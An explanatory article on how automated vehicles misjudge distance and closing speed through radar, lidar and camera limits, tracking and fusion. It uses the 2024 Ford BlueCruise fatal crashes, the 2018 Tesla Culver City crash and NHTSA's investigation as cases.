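# Sensor faults in automated driving: how vehicles misjudge distance and closing speed

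## How an automated vehicle estimates distance and closing speed

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or bus in which software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. To brake at the right moment, the software needs to know the distance to each object ahead and the closing speed (also called relative speed), which is the rate at which the gap between the vehicle and the object shrinks. It gets its readings from radar, which sends out radio waves and detects their echoes, lidar, which does the same with laser light, and cameras, which record images. The software then picks out the objects in those readings, follows each one from moment to moment, merges the results from the different sensors and predicts where each object will go. The last stage of the software, called the planner, chooses the vehicle's path, speed and braking.

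An error at any step can give the planner a wrong distance or closing speed. If a hazard appears farther away or slower to close than it is, the vehicle brakes late or not at all. The opposite error causes phantom braking, which is braking for a hazard that is not there.

Whether a human is ready to catch a mistake depends on the level of automation. The standard scale, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) from the engineering society SAE International, has six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does when it holds a gap to the car ahead. A Level 2 feature handles both while the driver supervises. From Level 3 upwards the system does the whole driving task, within set limits at Levels 3 and 4, and only systems at these higher levels are called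 automated driving systems. At Level 3 a human must still be ready to take over on request. Level 4 and 5 systems must bring the vehicle to a safe state by themselves, and Level 5 has no limits on place or weather.

An SAE level describes the feature in use, so one car can move between levels during a trip. SAE assigns roles according to how the system is designed, so a person who stops watching the road under Level 1 cruise control still counts as the driver. Automatic emergency braking is outside the scale because it acts only for a moment. Most of the automation on sale is Level 2. In China, 70.5 percent of passenger vehicles have Level 2 systems, according to industry ministry data in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, though the figure probably counts only new cars. With Level 2 systems, the driver is the last check on the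 software's estimates of distance and closing speed, and may not be watching the road.

### Time to collision and the braking it demands

Take a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph) with a stopped car 120 m ahead. The closing speed is 30 m/s. Dividing distance by closing speed gives the time to collision, the time left if neither party changes speed:

time to collision = 120 / 30 = 4 s

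The planner also needs to work out how hard to brake. A car that sheds speed v at a steady rate a takes v/a seconds to stop and covers v²/2a metres while doing so. Setting that distance equal to the gap d gives the necessary deceleration:

a = v² / 2d = 30² / (2 × 120) = 3.75 m/s²

That is firm braking, though well short of what tyres can deliver on a dry road. If the car ahead is moving at a constant speed instead of standing still, the same formula holds with the closing speed in place of v, because the rear car only has to slow to that car's speed.

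The two formulas combine into a = closing speed / (2 × time to collision), so the same time to collision can allow comfortable braking in town but leave too little time to brake on a motorway. In *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Reddy and Liu (2026) set a caution warning at 2.4 s and an imminent-collision warning at 1.5 s, to match the timing of US warning rules. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, avoiding a collision from those thresholds requires braking at 2.1 and 3.3 m/s². At 30 m/s, it requires 6.25 and 10 m/s², and the last figure is at or beyond the grip limit of ordinary tyres.

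The braking formula squares closing speed but not distance. A planner that places the stopped car 10 percent too far away commands braking of 3.4 m/s² instead of the required 3.75. If it has the distance right but the closing speed 10 percent too low, it commands only 3.0. An error in closing speed is therefore more dangerous than the same percentage error in distance, and most sensors do not measure closing speed directly.

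### Radar

Most automotive radar transmits chirps, short bursts of radio waves whose frequency rises at a steady rate. An echo from an object at distance R returns after a delay of 2R/c, where c is the speed of light. By then the outgoing chirp has reached a higher frequency. The receiver mixes the two signals and measures the difference between their frequencies, called the beat frequency. *RaMOD* (Fang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as f = 2SR/c, where S is the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises. The echo from a car 120 m ahead returns after 0.8 microseconds. If the chirp rises by 20 MHz every microsecond, the beat frequency is 16 MHz, from which the radar calculates the distance of 120 m. The smallest difference in distance at which the radar can separate two objects is c/(2B), where B is the total span of frequencies the chirp covers. For a span of 300 MHz, this limit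 is half a metre.

Speed takes more than one chirp. Suppose the radar sends the next chirp 20 microseconds later. In that time a car closing at 30 m/s comes only 0.6 mm nearer, far too little to show up in the beat frequency. But the wavelength of a typical automotive radar is itself only about 4 mm, and the round trip has shortened by 1.2 mm, so the echo arrives almost a third of a wave cycle out of step with the one before. This is the Doppler shift, the change in a wave's frequency that motion causes, and the radar reads it as a change of phase Δφ from chirp to chirp:

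v = λΔφ / 4πT

Here λ is the wavelength and T is the time between chirps. The radar can measure speed without comparing scans taken tenths of a second apart. Because phase repeats after a full turn, it can measure speeds unambiguously only up to λ/(4T) in either direction (about 49 m/s in this example), and a faster object's speed wraps around to a false value.

The radar also estimates the object's direction by comparing the phase of the echo across several antennas. *On the Characterization and Limits of 4D Radar for Aided Inertial Navigation* (2026) lists the full output of a typical unit as range, radial speed and angle of arrival. The angle is the weakest of the three measurements, and Reddy and Liu point out that a radar can detect that something is closing without resolving which lane it is in.

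Radar measures speed from the Doppler shift, which responds only to radial velocity, the part of an object's motion along the line of sight. Crossing velocity, the part at right angles to that line, produces no shift, so a parked vehicle's radar measures a speed near zero for a pedestrian walking straight across the road in front of it.

The reading is also relative to the moving sensor. When the vehicle travels at 30 m/s, every signpost, guardrail and parked car straight ahead approaches at 30 m/s, while the closing speed of a stationary object at an angle θ to the side is 30 × cos θ. To find an object's speed over the ground, the software has to subtract the vehicle's own motion. For the stopped car the result is 30 − 30 = 0, the same as for a sign or a barrier, so the software cannot tell them apart by speed alone.

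### Lidar

A lidar fires pulses of laser light and times their return. Light covers the distance twice, so

d = ct / 2

and the car 120 m ahead again returns its echo after 0.8 microseconds. An error of one nanosecond in the timing shifts the result by 15 cm. Sweeping the beam across the scene yields a point cloud, the set of 3D points that one scan returns. Compared with radar it is dense and sharp, and it shows the shape of a car as well as the presence of one.

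*Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) distinguishes lidars that time a pulse directly from those that read the phase of a continuously modulated beam and those that use chirps, as radar does. The paper also notes that scanning distorts the shape of a moving object in the point cloud, because the beam reaches each part of the object at a slightly different time. At ten scans a second, the gap to the stopped car shrinks by 3 m between the start of one scan and the start of the next, and software has to correct for this movement.

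A pulsed lidar measures position and brightness but not speed. *4DLidarOpen* (2026) describes conventional units as inferring motion mainly by matching objects over time. The system finds a car in two successive scans and divides the change in distance by the time between them. Dividing by such a short time magnifies any error in position. If each scan places the car to within 0.1 m, two scans a tenth of a second apart give its speed to within about 1.4 m/s, even if the scans are matched perfectly. Scans half a second apart reduce the error to about 0.3 m/s, but a vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 15 m in that time.

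*AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining five scans takes 500 ms, during which a car at 60 mph travels about 13 m. It also reports that an object between 200 and 400 m away returns only 13 to 15 points, even with the dense sensors used in the study. Those points may come from a different part of a car's bumper in each scan, and software that compares two scans can mistake the change for motion.

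Their paper is about the chirped alternative, FMCW (frequency-modulated continuous-wave) lidar, which measures a Doppler speed for every point in a single scan. They tested several object detectors with and without that speed. For moving cars beyond 200 m, adding it raised the average precision of one older single-scan detector from 33 to 67, on a scale of 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false finds. Four of the five authors work for Aeva, which makes the lidar, so they have a commercial interest in the size of the gain. The underlying physics is not in dispute, nor is the fact that chirped lidar, like radar, cannot measure motion across its line of sight. In one of the paper's images, a bus drives across the view. Its front registers as moving away from the sensor, its rear as moving towards it and its middle as stationary, though the whole bus is moving at one speed.

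The two kinds of sensor gave different information in the seconds before an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact and immediately estimated a speed. The pulsed lidar first detected an object 0.4 s later, and the system could not determine its velocity because there was no earlier scan to compare it with.

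### Cameras

A camera measures neither distance nor speed. It records directions, and the software has to infer the rest. The basic relation comes from similar triangles: an object of real size H at distance Z covers h pixels in the image, and

Z = fH / h

where f is the focal length of the lens in pixels. With f = 2,000, a car 1.8 m wide and 120 m away covers 30 pixels.

The formula works only if H is known, and a single image does not supply it. Reddy and Liu note that the same pattern of pixels can come from a small object nearby or a large one far away. Early systems assumed a typical vehicle width or a flat road, and any error in these assumptions caused an error in the estimated distance. If the software assumes a width of 1.8 m for a truck that is 2.5 m wide, it estimates a true distance of 120 m as 86 m. Reddy and Liu instead measure the characters on the rear licence plate, which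 US rules require to be between 63 and 72 mm tall. Their road recordings reach only about 10 m and have no independently surveyed distances for comparison, so they provide little evidence of performance at highway range, but the error analysis is general.

When a camera estimates a car's distance from the size of its image, the relative error in distance equals the relative error in image size. For a given pixel error, doubling the distance quadruples the error in metres. If a car 120 m away spans 30 pixels, an error of half a pixel is 1.7 percent, or 2 m. At 240 m the same car spans 15 pixels, and half a pixel is 3.3 percent, or 8 m.

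Many current systems replace the assumed width with a neural network that has learned from large collections of images how near and distant things look. Reddy and Liu warn that a network trained on relative depth is correct only up to an unknown overall scale, and that one trained to output metres still depends on the scale and lens properties of its training images. Its distance estimates can shift when it is used with a different camera or in a different country. Two cameras mounted side by side avoid this guesswork because the offset between their images gives distance directly, but only while the cameras stay aligned despite heat, cold and vibration.

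Closing speed comes from how fast the image grows. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) gets it by differentiating the distance formula: the rate of change of Z is −Z × ḣ/h, where ḣ is the growth of the image in pixels per second. Dividing distance by closing speed then leaves something surprisingly simple:

time to collision = h / ḣ

Time to collision can be calculated without knowing the vehicle's real size H. The image of the stopped vehicle is 30 pixels wide and growing by 7.5 pixels a second, so the time to collision is 30 / 7.5 = 4 s, whether the vehicle is a hatchback or a truck. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera* (2003), Stein, Mano and Shashua derived bounds on how accurately one camera can estimate range and its rate of change for cruise control. Dagan, Mano and colleagues, from the same group, then computed time to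 collision directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image in *Forward collision warning with a single camera*. They called these the natural measurements for a vision system.

The weakness is that the image grows so little. In a tenth of a second, the image of the stopped car widens by 0.75 pixels. If the same car were driving away at 20 m/s, its image would widen by 0.25 pixels. The difference between a car that requires immediate braking and one that does not is half a pixel, which is also Reddy and Liu's figure for the ordinary measuring error. At this distance, a camera therefore has to track the car for some time to distinguish the two cases.

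### From readings to tracks

The vehicle has to identify objects from raw sensor readings. A radar's processor starts with a large grid of cells, one for each combination of distance, angle and speed. It keeps only the cells where the echo stands out from the background and permanently discards weaker echoes. In one frame that Fang and colleagues show, this step reduces 12.5 million cells to 262 points, 157 of them from stationary objects. Software then groups neighbouring points into clusters. For camera images and lidar point clouds, a neural network usually does the equivalent job by drawing a box around each car, cyclist or pedestrian. Both methods produce detections, each giving an object's location at one instant.

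The next step links detections over time. A track is the system's running record of one object, including its past positions and estimated speed. *CDKF-Track* (2026) describes a common method called tracking by detection, in which a detector proposes boxes and a separate step either attaches each box to an existing track or starts a new one. In *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026), the software first predicts where each tracked object should be now. It then scores how poorly each detection matches each track, discards implausible pairs, and chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total score. The software updates each matched track with the new reading. An unmatched track keeps its predicted position, and the software deletes it after enough misses.

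Pairing errors affect speed estimates more than distance estimates. If the software attaches the reflection of a road sign 3 m behind a car to that car's track, the distance is off by 3 m, which hardly matters at 120 m. But if the software calculates speed from that reading and a correct one taken a tenth of a second earlier, the speed is off by 30 m/s.

The usual tool for taking in a new reading without overreacting to it is the Kalman filter, which alternates between a prediction and a correction. In the version that Reddy and Liu use, the filter stores two numbers for each object, distance and rate of change of distance, along with a measure of how uncertain each one is. In the prediction step it assumes that the closing speed has stayed the same, moves the distance forward accordingly and increases the uncertainty a little. In the correction step it compares the prediction with the new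 measurement and moves part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The gain K depends on whether the prediction or the measurement has been more reliable. For distance, it is p / (p + R), where p is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement, so a noisy sensor has a small gain and barely changes the estimate. Reddy and Liu let R grow with distance, from a spread of about 2 cm at 1 m to 23 cm at 10 m. A second gain corrects the speed using the same difference between measurement and prediction.

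The filter takes time to correct a track that starts with the wrong speed. Suppose it estimates a closing speed of 10 m/s for a car 120 m ahead, when the true speed is 30 m/s. A tenth of a second later, it predicts a distance of 119 m, but the sensor measures 117 m. With a gain of 0.5 for distance and 1 per second for speed, the filter updates its distance estimate to 118 m and raises its closing speed estimate to 12 m/s. If the cycle repeats with perfect distance readings, the speed estimate reaches about 23 m/s after half a second and 29 m/s after a full second, by which time the gap has shrunk by 30 m. Larger gains would correct the error sooner, but they would also turn every small fluctuation in the distance reading into a jump in estimated speed, which causes phantom braking.

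A radar shortens this delay because it measures speed, so the filter can correct its speed estimate directly. When a lidar or camera first detects an object, there are no earlier readings, so the designer has to choose a starting value for the object's speed. Zero and the speed of surrounding traffic are both reasonable choices, but either is sometimes badly wrong.

Every reading also needs the correct time stamp because the scene keeps moving during the data age, the time between a measurement and its use by the planner. At 30 m/s, a reading that is a tenth of a second old is 3 m out of date. Malvezzi, Musiu and colleagues (2026), who build software for racing cars, found in *RAGE* that the delay inside their radars was large enough that they stamp each reading with its capture time instead of its arrival time.

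### Fusion, path prediction and the planner

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate. The standard rule weights each sensor by the inverse of its variance. If radar gives 120 m with a typical error of 0.5 m and a camera gives 110 m with a typical error of 5 m, radar gets a hundred times the weight, and the fused distance is 119.9 m. Reddy and Liu note that the rule is optimal when the measurements are unbiased, and argue that adding a weak measurement can therefore only sharpen the result or expose a disagreement. Their argument depends on the error figures being accurate. If the radar's 120 m comes from an overhead sign and the camera's 110 m from a real truck, the rule still returns 119.9 m with a claimed accuracy of half a metre, and the calculation does not detect that the measurements came from different objects. Reddy and Liu's own system has a mild form of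 this problem. Three of its measurements rely on the same assumed letter height, so if that height is wrong, all three agree on the wrong distance. As an independent check, the system also measures the spacing of the plate's mounting holes, which does not depend on the letters.

A vehicle can also rank its tracking methods instead of using simple weighting. According to the NTSB, the Uber vehicle, which carried one lidar, eight radars and ten cameras, gave some tracking methods priority over others and also considered how recent each observation was.

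In the same account, the vehicle's software tracked each detected object, calculated its heading and velocity, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It inferred the object's goal from its class, normally assuming, for example, that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It then generated several possible paths from the goal and the object's past positions, and updated them with every new detection. If one of these paths crossed the automated vehicle's path, the planner changed its motion plan.

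A planner also works under limits on how hard it may brake. Uber's developmental system limited planned braking to 7 m/s², and it limited jerk, the rate at which the braking itself could build up, to 5 m/s³. Harder situations were for the human operator to handle. Under those limits full braking takes 1.4 s to build up, and a car at 30 m/s needs about 85 m to stop. (Uber was testing on city and rural roads at up to 45 mph, so the system itself did not face that case in Tempe.)

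### What a wrong speed does

A planner acts on what the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method, calls a process model, meaning a controller's internal beliefs about the thing it controls and its surroundings. These beliefs are stored values, such as "the car ahead is moving at 20 m/s". Sensor feedback updates them, and the controller's actions can become unsafe when wrong, missing or late feedback leaves the values different from reality. Thomas (2018), in slides that introduce the method, divides a process model into the current state, the ways that state can change, and the relationships that must hold among the variables. For an automated vehicle, the tracks are the current state and the Kalman filter's assumption of steady speed is one of the ways the state can change, and either can be wrong.

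Suppose the car from the earlier example is travelling at 30 m/s toward a stopped car 120 m ahead, and its process model has the correct distance but puts the stopped car's speed at 20 m/s.

| | What is there: a stopped car | What the planner works with: a car at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 120 m | 120 m |
| Closing speed | 30 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Time to collision | 4 s | 12 s |
| Necessary deceleration | 3.75 m/s² | 0.42 m/s² |

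The planner's arithmetic is correct. Twelve seconds is a long time, and braking at 0.42 m/s² is hardly more than lifting off the accelerator. But if the vehicle brakes at that rate, after one second it is 90 m from the stopped car and needs 4.9 m/s² to stop in time. After two seconds it is 61 m away and needs 7.0 m/s², the most Uber's system allowed. After three seconds it needs 13 m/s², which no ordinary car can achieve. With the limit on jerk as well, the planner could have stopped in time only by acting within about 1.3 s of the start.

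A correct distance does not solve the problem either. Two seconds in, the planner has an accurate reading of 61 m, but as long as it assumes the other car is travelling at 20 m/s, it computes a necessary deceleration of only 0.7 m/s². The shrinking distance helps only if the software uses it to revise the speed. The tracker makes this revision, which took the filter in the earlier example most of a second.

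### Four causes of a wrong estimate

The same 20 m/s can get into the process model in four quite different ways, and they call for different repairs.

A sensor can stop working properly when its electronics fail, a knock in a car park turns its housing a few degrees, or mud covers the lens. Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with such faults, usually through self-tests, spare sensors and a way to stop the vehicle safely. The vehicle can often detect these faults, because a dead sensor stops sending data and a failing circuit can set a fault code.

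A sensor can be outside its limits without being faulty, in which case no fault code appears. Examples are a radar facing crossing traffic, a camera that has to judge half a pixel of growth in an object's image, and a pulsed lidar that has scanned a new object only once. The designer has to know these limits and either add a different kind of sensor or have the vehicle slow down when a sensor reaches them.

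Spoofing means deliberately sending a sensor false signals so that it reports objects, distances or speeds that are not real. Lidar calculates distance from travel time, so a false echo that arrives 0.1 microseconds after the true one would place an object 15 m too far away. A spoofed sensor may be working properly and well within its limits, so defences have to look for signs that a signal did not come from a real object.

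Finally, the software can misinterpret sound data. It may match a detection to the wrong track, start with a bad speed estimate, misclassify an object or rely on the wrong sensor during fusion. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip that ended in the Tempe crash. Errors of this kind have to be fixed in the tracking and prediction software, because new sensors do not correct them.

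Safety standards make some of these distinctions but not all. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the system's specification or performance falls short. It leaves faults to the ISO 26262 series and excludes cybersecurity threats. BSI, the British standards body, describes the same split between performance limits and system failures. ISO 21448 covers both a sensor at its limits and software that misreads good data, though the first calls for better sensing and the second for better code. Mud on a lens is harder to classify because it stops the sensor from working although no component has failed.

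## Ford BlueCruise, 2024: stopped cars at highway speed

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E electric cars ran into stopped vehicles on US interstate highways, eight days apart and both at more than 70 mph. Three people died. Both cars were running BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in a mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on Ford-approved highways. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered to avoid the collisions.

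Each car had a mid-range radar in the centre of the front bumper, short-range radars at the corners and a camera at the top of the windscreen. Three functions used these sensors to respond to traffic ahead. Adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that manages speed, slows the car for slower vehicles. Forward collision warning sounds a chime and shows the driver a message on the instrument panel. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the driver has not reacted enough to a hazard.

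### San Antonio, 24 February

At 9:48 p.m. the Mach-E was heading east in the centre lane of Interstate 10 at a steady speed of about 75 mph, where the limit was 70. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The NTSB could not determine why, though the Honda's driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes impairment.

The road was dry, straight and lit, and a driver could have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet (about 400 m) away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A woman driving a Chevrolet reached it first and changed lanes in a hurry. She estimated that the collision happened 5 to 15 seconds later, and the NTSB concluded that her car had not hidden the Honda from the Ford. The Ford struck the Honda at 74.7 mph, and the Honda's driver died.

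What the radar and camera detected is unknown because the BlueCruise module that stores detections and camera images around a crash stored nothing. Ford suggested that the impact may have cut the module's power. The airbag module's record shows that emergency braking was switched on but the car never requested braking.

The driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for between 0.4 s and 1 s in total (the NTSB gives both figures). Ford's driver monitoring camera issues an alert after the driver looks away for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2 s glance at the road resets the timer. It had alerted him 29 s and 8 s before the crash, but the system rated him attentive for those final five seconds. The NTSB gave his distraction and overreliance on the automation as the probable cause, and listed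 the Ford systems' inability to detect and respond to the stationary car as a contributing factor.

### Philadelphia, 3 March

The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on Interstate 95, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Street lamps stood 170 feet before the spot and 114 feet beyond it, but little of their light fell on the stopped cars. The Mach-E approached in the left lane at 71 to 72 mph. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of it swerved around the stopped cars, and its driver lost control and hit the barriers.

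This time the module worked. It logged an entry every 0.2 s for the last two seconds. The entries cover only the lead vehicle, the one the software has identified as the next vehicle in the lane. The true distance to the Elantra in the table is calculated from the Ford's recorded speed.

| Time before impact | True distance to the Elantra | Lead vehicle in the log | Logged time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
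| 2.0 s | 64 m | Moving, 71 m ahead, 4.65 m to the right | 7.3 s |
| 1.8 s | 57 m | Moving, 71 m ahead, 5.05 m to the right | 7.2 s |
| 1.6 s to 0.6 s | 51 m to 19 m | None | None |
| 0.4 s | 13 m | Stationary, 15 m ahead, 0.45 m to the left | 0.4 s |
| 0.2 s | 6 m | Stationary, 8 m ahead, 0.75 m to the left | 0.2 s |

The first two log entries gave a plausible distance and closing speed for a real vehicle, but that vehicle was not the Elantra. Dividing 71 m by 7.3 s gives a closing speed of 9.7 m/s, so the vehicle was travelling at about 49 mph, and its position puts it in the centre lane just beyond the Elantra. The NTSB concluded that it was probably the Genesis, which was moving out of the Ford's path. Following the Genesis required a deceleration of only 0.7 m/s², whereas stopping short of the Elantra, which was 2 s away with a closing speed of 31.8 m/s, required 7.9 m/s².

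Then the Genesis disappeared from the log, and for about a second the software registered no lead vehicle. An image that the camera saved 1 s before impact shows the Elantra roughly 100 feet ahead, with its rear lamps either lit or reflecting the Ford's headlights. The camera software registered no threat and no blockage of the lens.

The Elantra first appeared in the log 0.4 s before impact, correctly classed as stationary and at about the right distance. The NTSB thinks this detection most likely came from the radar, because the camera had found no threat. A car braking at 1 g from 71 mph needs about 55 m to stop, allowing 0.2 s for the brakes to build up. The Mach-E therefore had to start braking 1.7 s before impact, almost exactly when the Genesis was dropping out of the log. By 0.4 s it was far too late to avoid the crash, and full braking would have taken only about 7 mph off the impact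 speed. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 s, but nobody knows whether the driver saw or heard it.

The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph. The Elantra's driver, who was getting out, and the Prius's driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, both died. The Ford's driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal limit of 0.08, and was holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Because her eyes were pointed forward, the monitoring system recorded her as watching the road. The NTSB found that her impairment and distraction were the probable cause, and that her speed and Ford's failure to limit it contributed. Unlike in San Antonio, it did not list the missed detection as a contributing factor.

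The NTSB also found, based on the Mach-E's performance in standard test protocols, that the warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help at 45 mph. But if the car had again detected the Elantra only at 15 m, braking at 1 g from 45 mph would still have left it hitting the Elantra at about 27 mph. It might have detected the Elantra sooner, though, because a slower approach would have given the camera more time to recognise it.

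### Why a stopped car is hard for radar

A radar cannot tell a stopped car from signs, guardrails, bridge supports and manhole covers by speed alone, so it has to locate the object precisely, which depends on angle, its weakest measurement. If a radar is mounted 0.5 m above the road and the underside of an overpass is 5 m above the road, then at 120 m the overpass is only 2.1 degrees above a car in the lane. The smallest angle an antenna array can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the size of the array, so with a 4 mm wavelength the array would have to be about 11 cm tall to separate the two. Car radars have mostly spread their antennas sideways, to tell lanes apart, so their arrays have little height. At 40 m the angle is 6.4 degrees, which is much easier to resolve, but a car at 72 mph covers 40 m in 1.2 s.

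Hills make this worse, because a car on an upward slope ahead appears higher in the radar's view, as an overpass does. Curves cause a similar problem sideways. The Philadelphia crash happened on a right-hand bend that had a radius of 5,729 feet (1,746 m) before construction work tightened it. Even at the original radius, the lane shifts about 4 m to the right over 120 m. At that distance, a radar pointing straight ahead is aimed past the left edge of the lane, at the steel barrier, and the Elantra would have been to the right of its aim. The software needs the shape of the road to determine which stationary echo comes from an object in the car's path.

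The usual remedy is to discard stationary echoes or give them little weight, unless the sensors have already tracked the object moving. That motion is good evidence that a car braking to a halt ahead is a vehicle, but the sensors have no such evidence for a car that broke down ten minutes earlier. The NTSB notes that carmakers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle that only the radar has detected. The car can therefore fail to brake even when the radar has measured the distance and closing speed correctly.

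### Ford's speed rule

According to the NTSB, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph. Ford defines stationary vehicles as those that the sensors have never interpreted as moving. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, instead gives the cut-off as 62 mph or above. That is 100 km/h, which may be the number in the software. Both Mach-Es were travelling well above either speed, so their cruise control would not have braked even if the sensors had identified the stopped cars perfectly.

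Ford's reason was phantom braking. Its engineers were concerned that the system would mistake signs, overpasses or bridge supports for stopped vehicles, and that the sudden braking would endanger surrounding traffic. They told the NTSB that the system is more likely to pick the wrong target at longer range, and that higher speeds require longer range.

The arithmetic supports this argument. Cruise control brakes gently, and at, say, 3 m/s², a car needs 67 m to stop from 45 mph and 187 m from 75 mph. At 187 m the overpass is only 1.4 degrees above the car in the lane. False alarms also add up across a fleet. Dnistran, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, reports that drivers have covered a billion miles in the hands-free mode. If there were one bridge or overhead sign per mile, and the software mistook one in 100,000 for a stopped car, it would have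 caused 10,000 phantom brakings, many of them with another car close behind.

But the rule discards correct detections along with false ones, and BlueCruise keeps working above the 65 mph cut-off, up to 80 mph hands-free and 113 mph hands-on. At those speeds, the driver is responsible for noticing any car that was already stopped. The NTSB found that the owner's manual warns in general terms that cruise control does not prevent crashes, but does not specifically state that it ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph. Drivers have little reason to suspect this from ordinary use, since the same car slows smoothly for moving traffic at 75 mph and can slow for stopped cars in town.

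The NTSB accepted that false alarms are a concern for any collision avoidance system, and it did not ask Ford to change the speed rule. It asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, to limit how far above the speed limit the system will go (at the time, up to 20 mph), and to improve the driver monitoring. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that would set a maximum speed for each automated system according to what the system can handle. These guidelines seem the most promising of the recommendations. If the sensors cannot reliably identify stopped cars above 65 mph, a carmaker can either stop responding to stopped cars above that speed or stop offering hands-free driving there, and Ford chose the first.

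### Emergency braking as the backup

Ford's cut-off does not apply to emergency braking, which the manual describes as detecting moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. However, emergency braking requires a high level of confidence from radar and camera together. The software scores its confidence in each detection from 0 to 5 and permits braking only at 5. In the Philadelphia log, the confidence was 0 in every entry.

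The high threshold serves the same purpose as the speed rule. Designers require more evidence for braking than for a warning because a false emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash, while a false warning is only a nuisance. On the Mach-E, radar alone can trigger the warning for a moving object, but emergency braking also needs the camera, which is the weaker sensor at night. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed, in the dark, with other cars manoeuvring nearby.

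So the backup was weakest in the conditions in which the cruise control was programmed to do nothing. None of the main test programmes had examined it in those conditions. When Ford built these cars, the US government tested emergency braking for a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph, as did the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. The European programme, Euro NCAP, tested it at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all three.

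### Culver City, 2018

Six years earlier, a Tesla had failed in a similar way, in daylight and at much lower speed. On the morning of 22 January 2018, a 2014 Model S was following another vehicle along Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, with Autopilot steering and controlling its speed. A fire engine was parked diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing, at the scene of an earlier crash. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, a maneuver called a cut-out, 3 to 4 s before the Tesla hit the fire engine. The Genesis in Philadelphia may also have made a cut-out, but the log is too short to tell.

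When the lead vehicle left, the Tesla's cruise control had no target and accelerated as it would on an empty road, from 21 mph towards the driver's set speed of 80 mph. The car detected a stationary object and sounded a warning 0.49 s before it struck the fire engine at 31 mph. Nobody was in the fire engine, and the driver reported no injuries.

Three seconds before impact, the fire engine was about 35 m away, and the car could have stopped from 21 mph in that distance by braking at 1.3 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. By the time of the warning, it would have had to brake at about 13 m/s², more than the tyres could deliver, because for 2.5 s it had detected no object in its lane and had been speeding up.

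Emergency braking did not activate, and the car was going too slowly for a high-speed cut-off to explain this. Tesla told the NTSB that the system needed radar and camera to agree, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent the classification of an object as a target. The back of a fire engine seen at an angle may well be such a shape, but this is a guess because camera data were not available.

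Autopilot was on for 29 minutes, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time. The NTSB's *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck* gives the probable cause as the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system, his use of it against the manufacturer's guidance, and an Autopilot design that let him disengage from driving.

### NHTSA's investigation

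NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise in April 2024, after the two fatal crashes. On 17 January 2025 it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis (EA25001), a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024.

By then NHTSA had collected 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports involving Fords with BlueCruise or a related hands-on system that uses the same cruise control. Besides the two fatal crashes, it found four in which a Ford ran into a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Many owners also reported that the cruise control had not reacted to a stopped or slow car. They often said this surprised them, and that only hard braking, by themselves or the emergency system, had prevented a collision. According to the agency, the system's limits in detecting stationary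 vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be factors in the crashes and in several similar near misses.

These counts are probably too low, because a carmaker can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterwards, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month afterwards, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

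In June 2025 NHTSA asked Ford how closing speed, lighting, illuminated taillights and the hazard's position affect the system's performance (*Information Request ID EA25001-01*, 2025). It also asked for the engineering justification of any design choice that restricts braking according to speed or type of hazard, the reasons for each threshold, and the alternatives Ford considered. Ford's rate of false detections at different speeds would be the most useful evidence for judging whether 62 or 65 mph was a reasonable cut-off.

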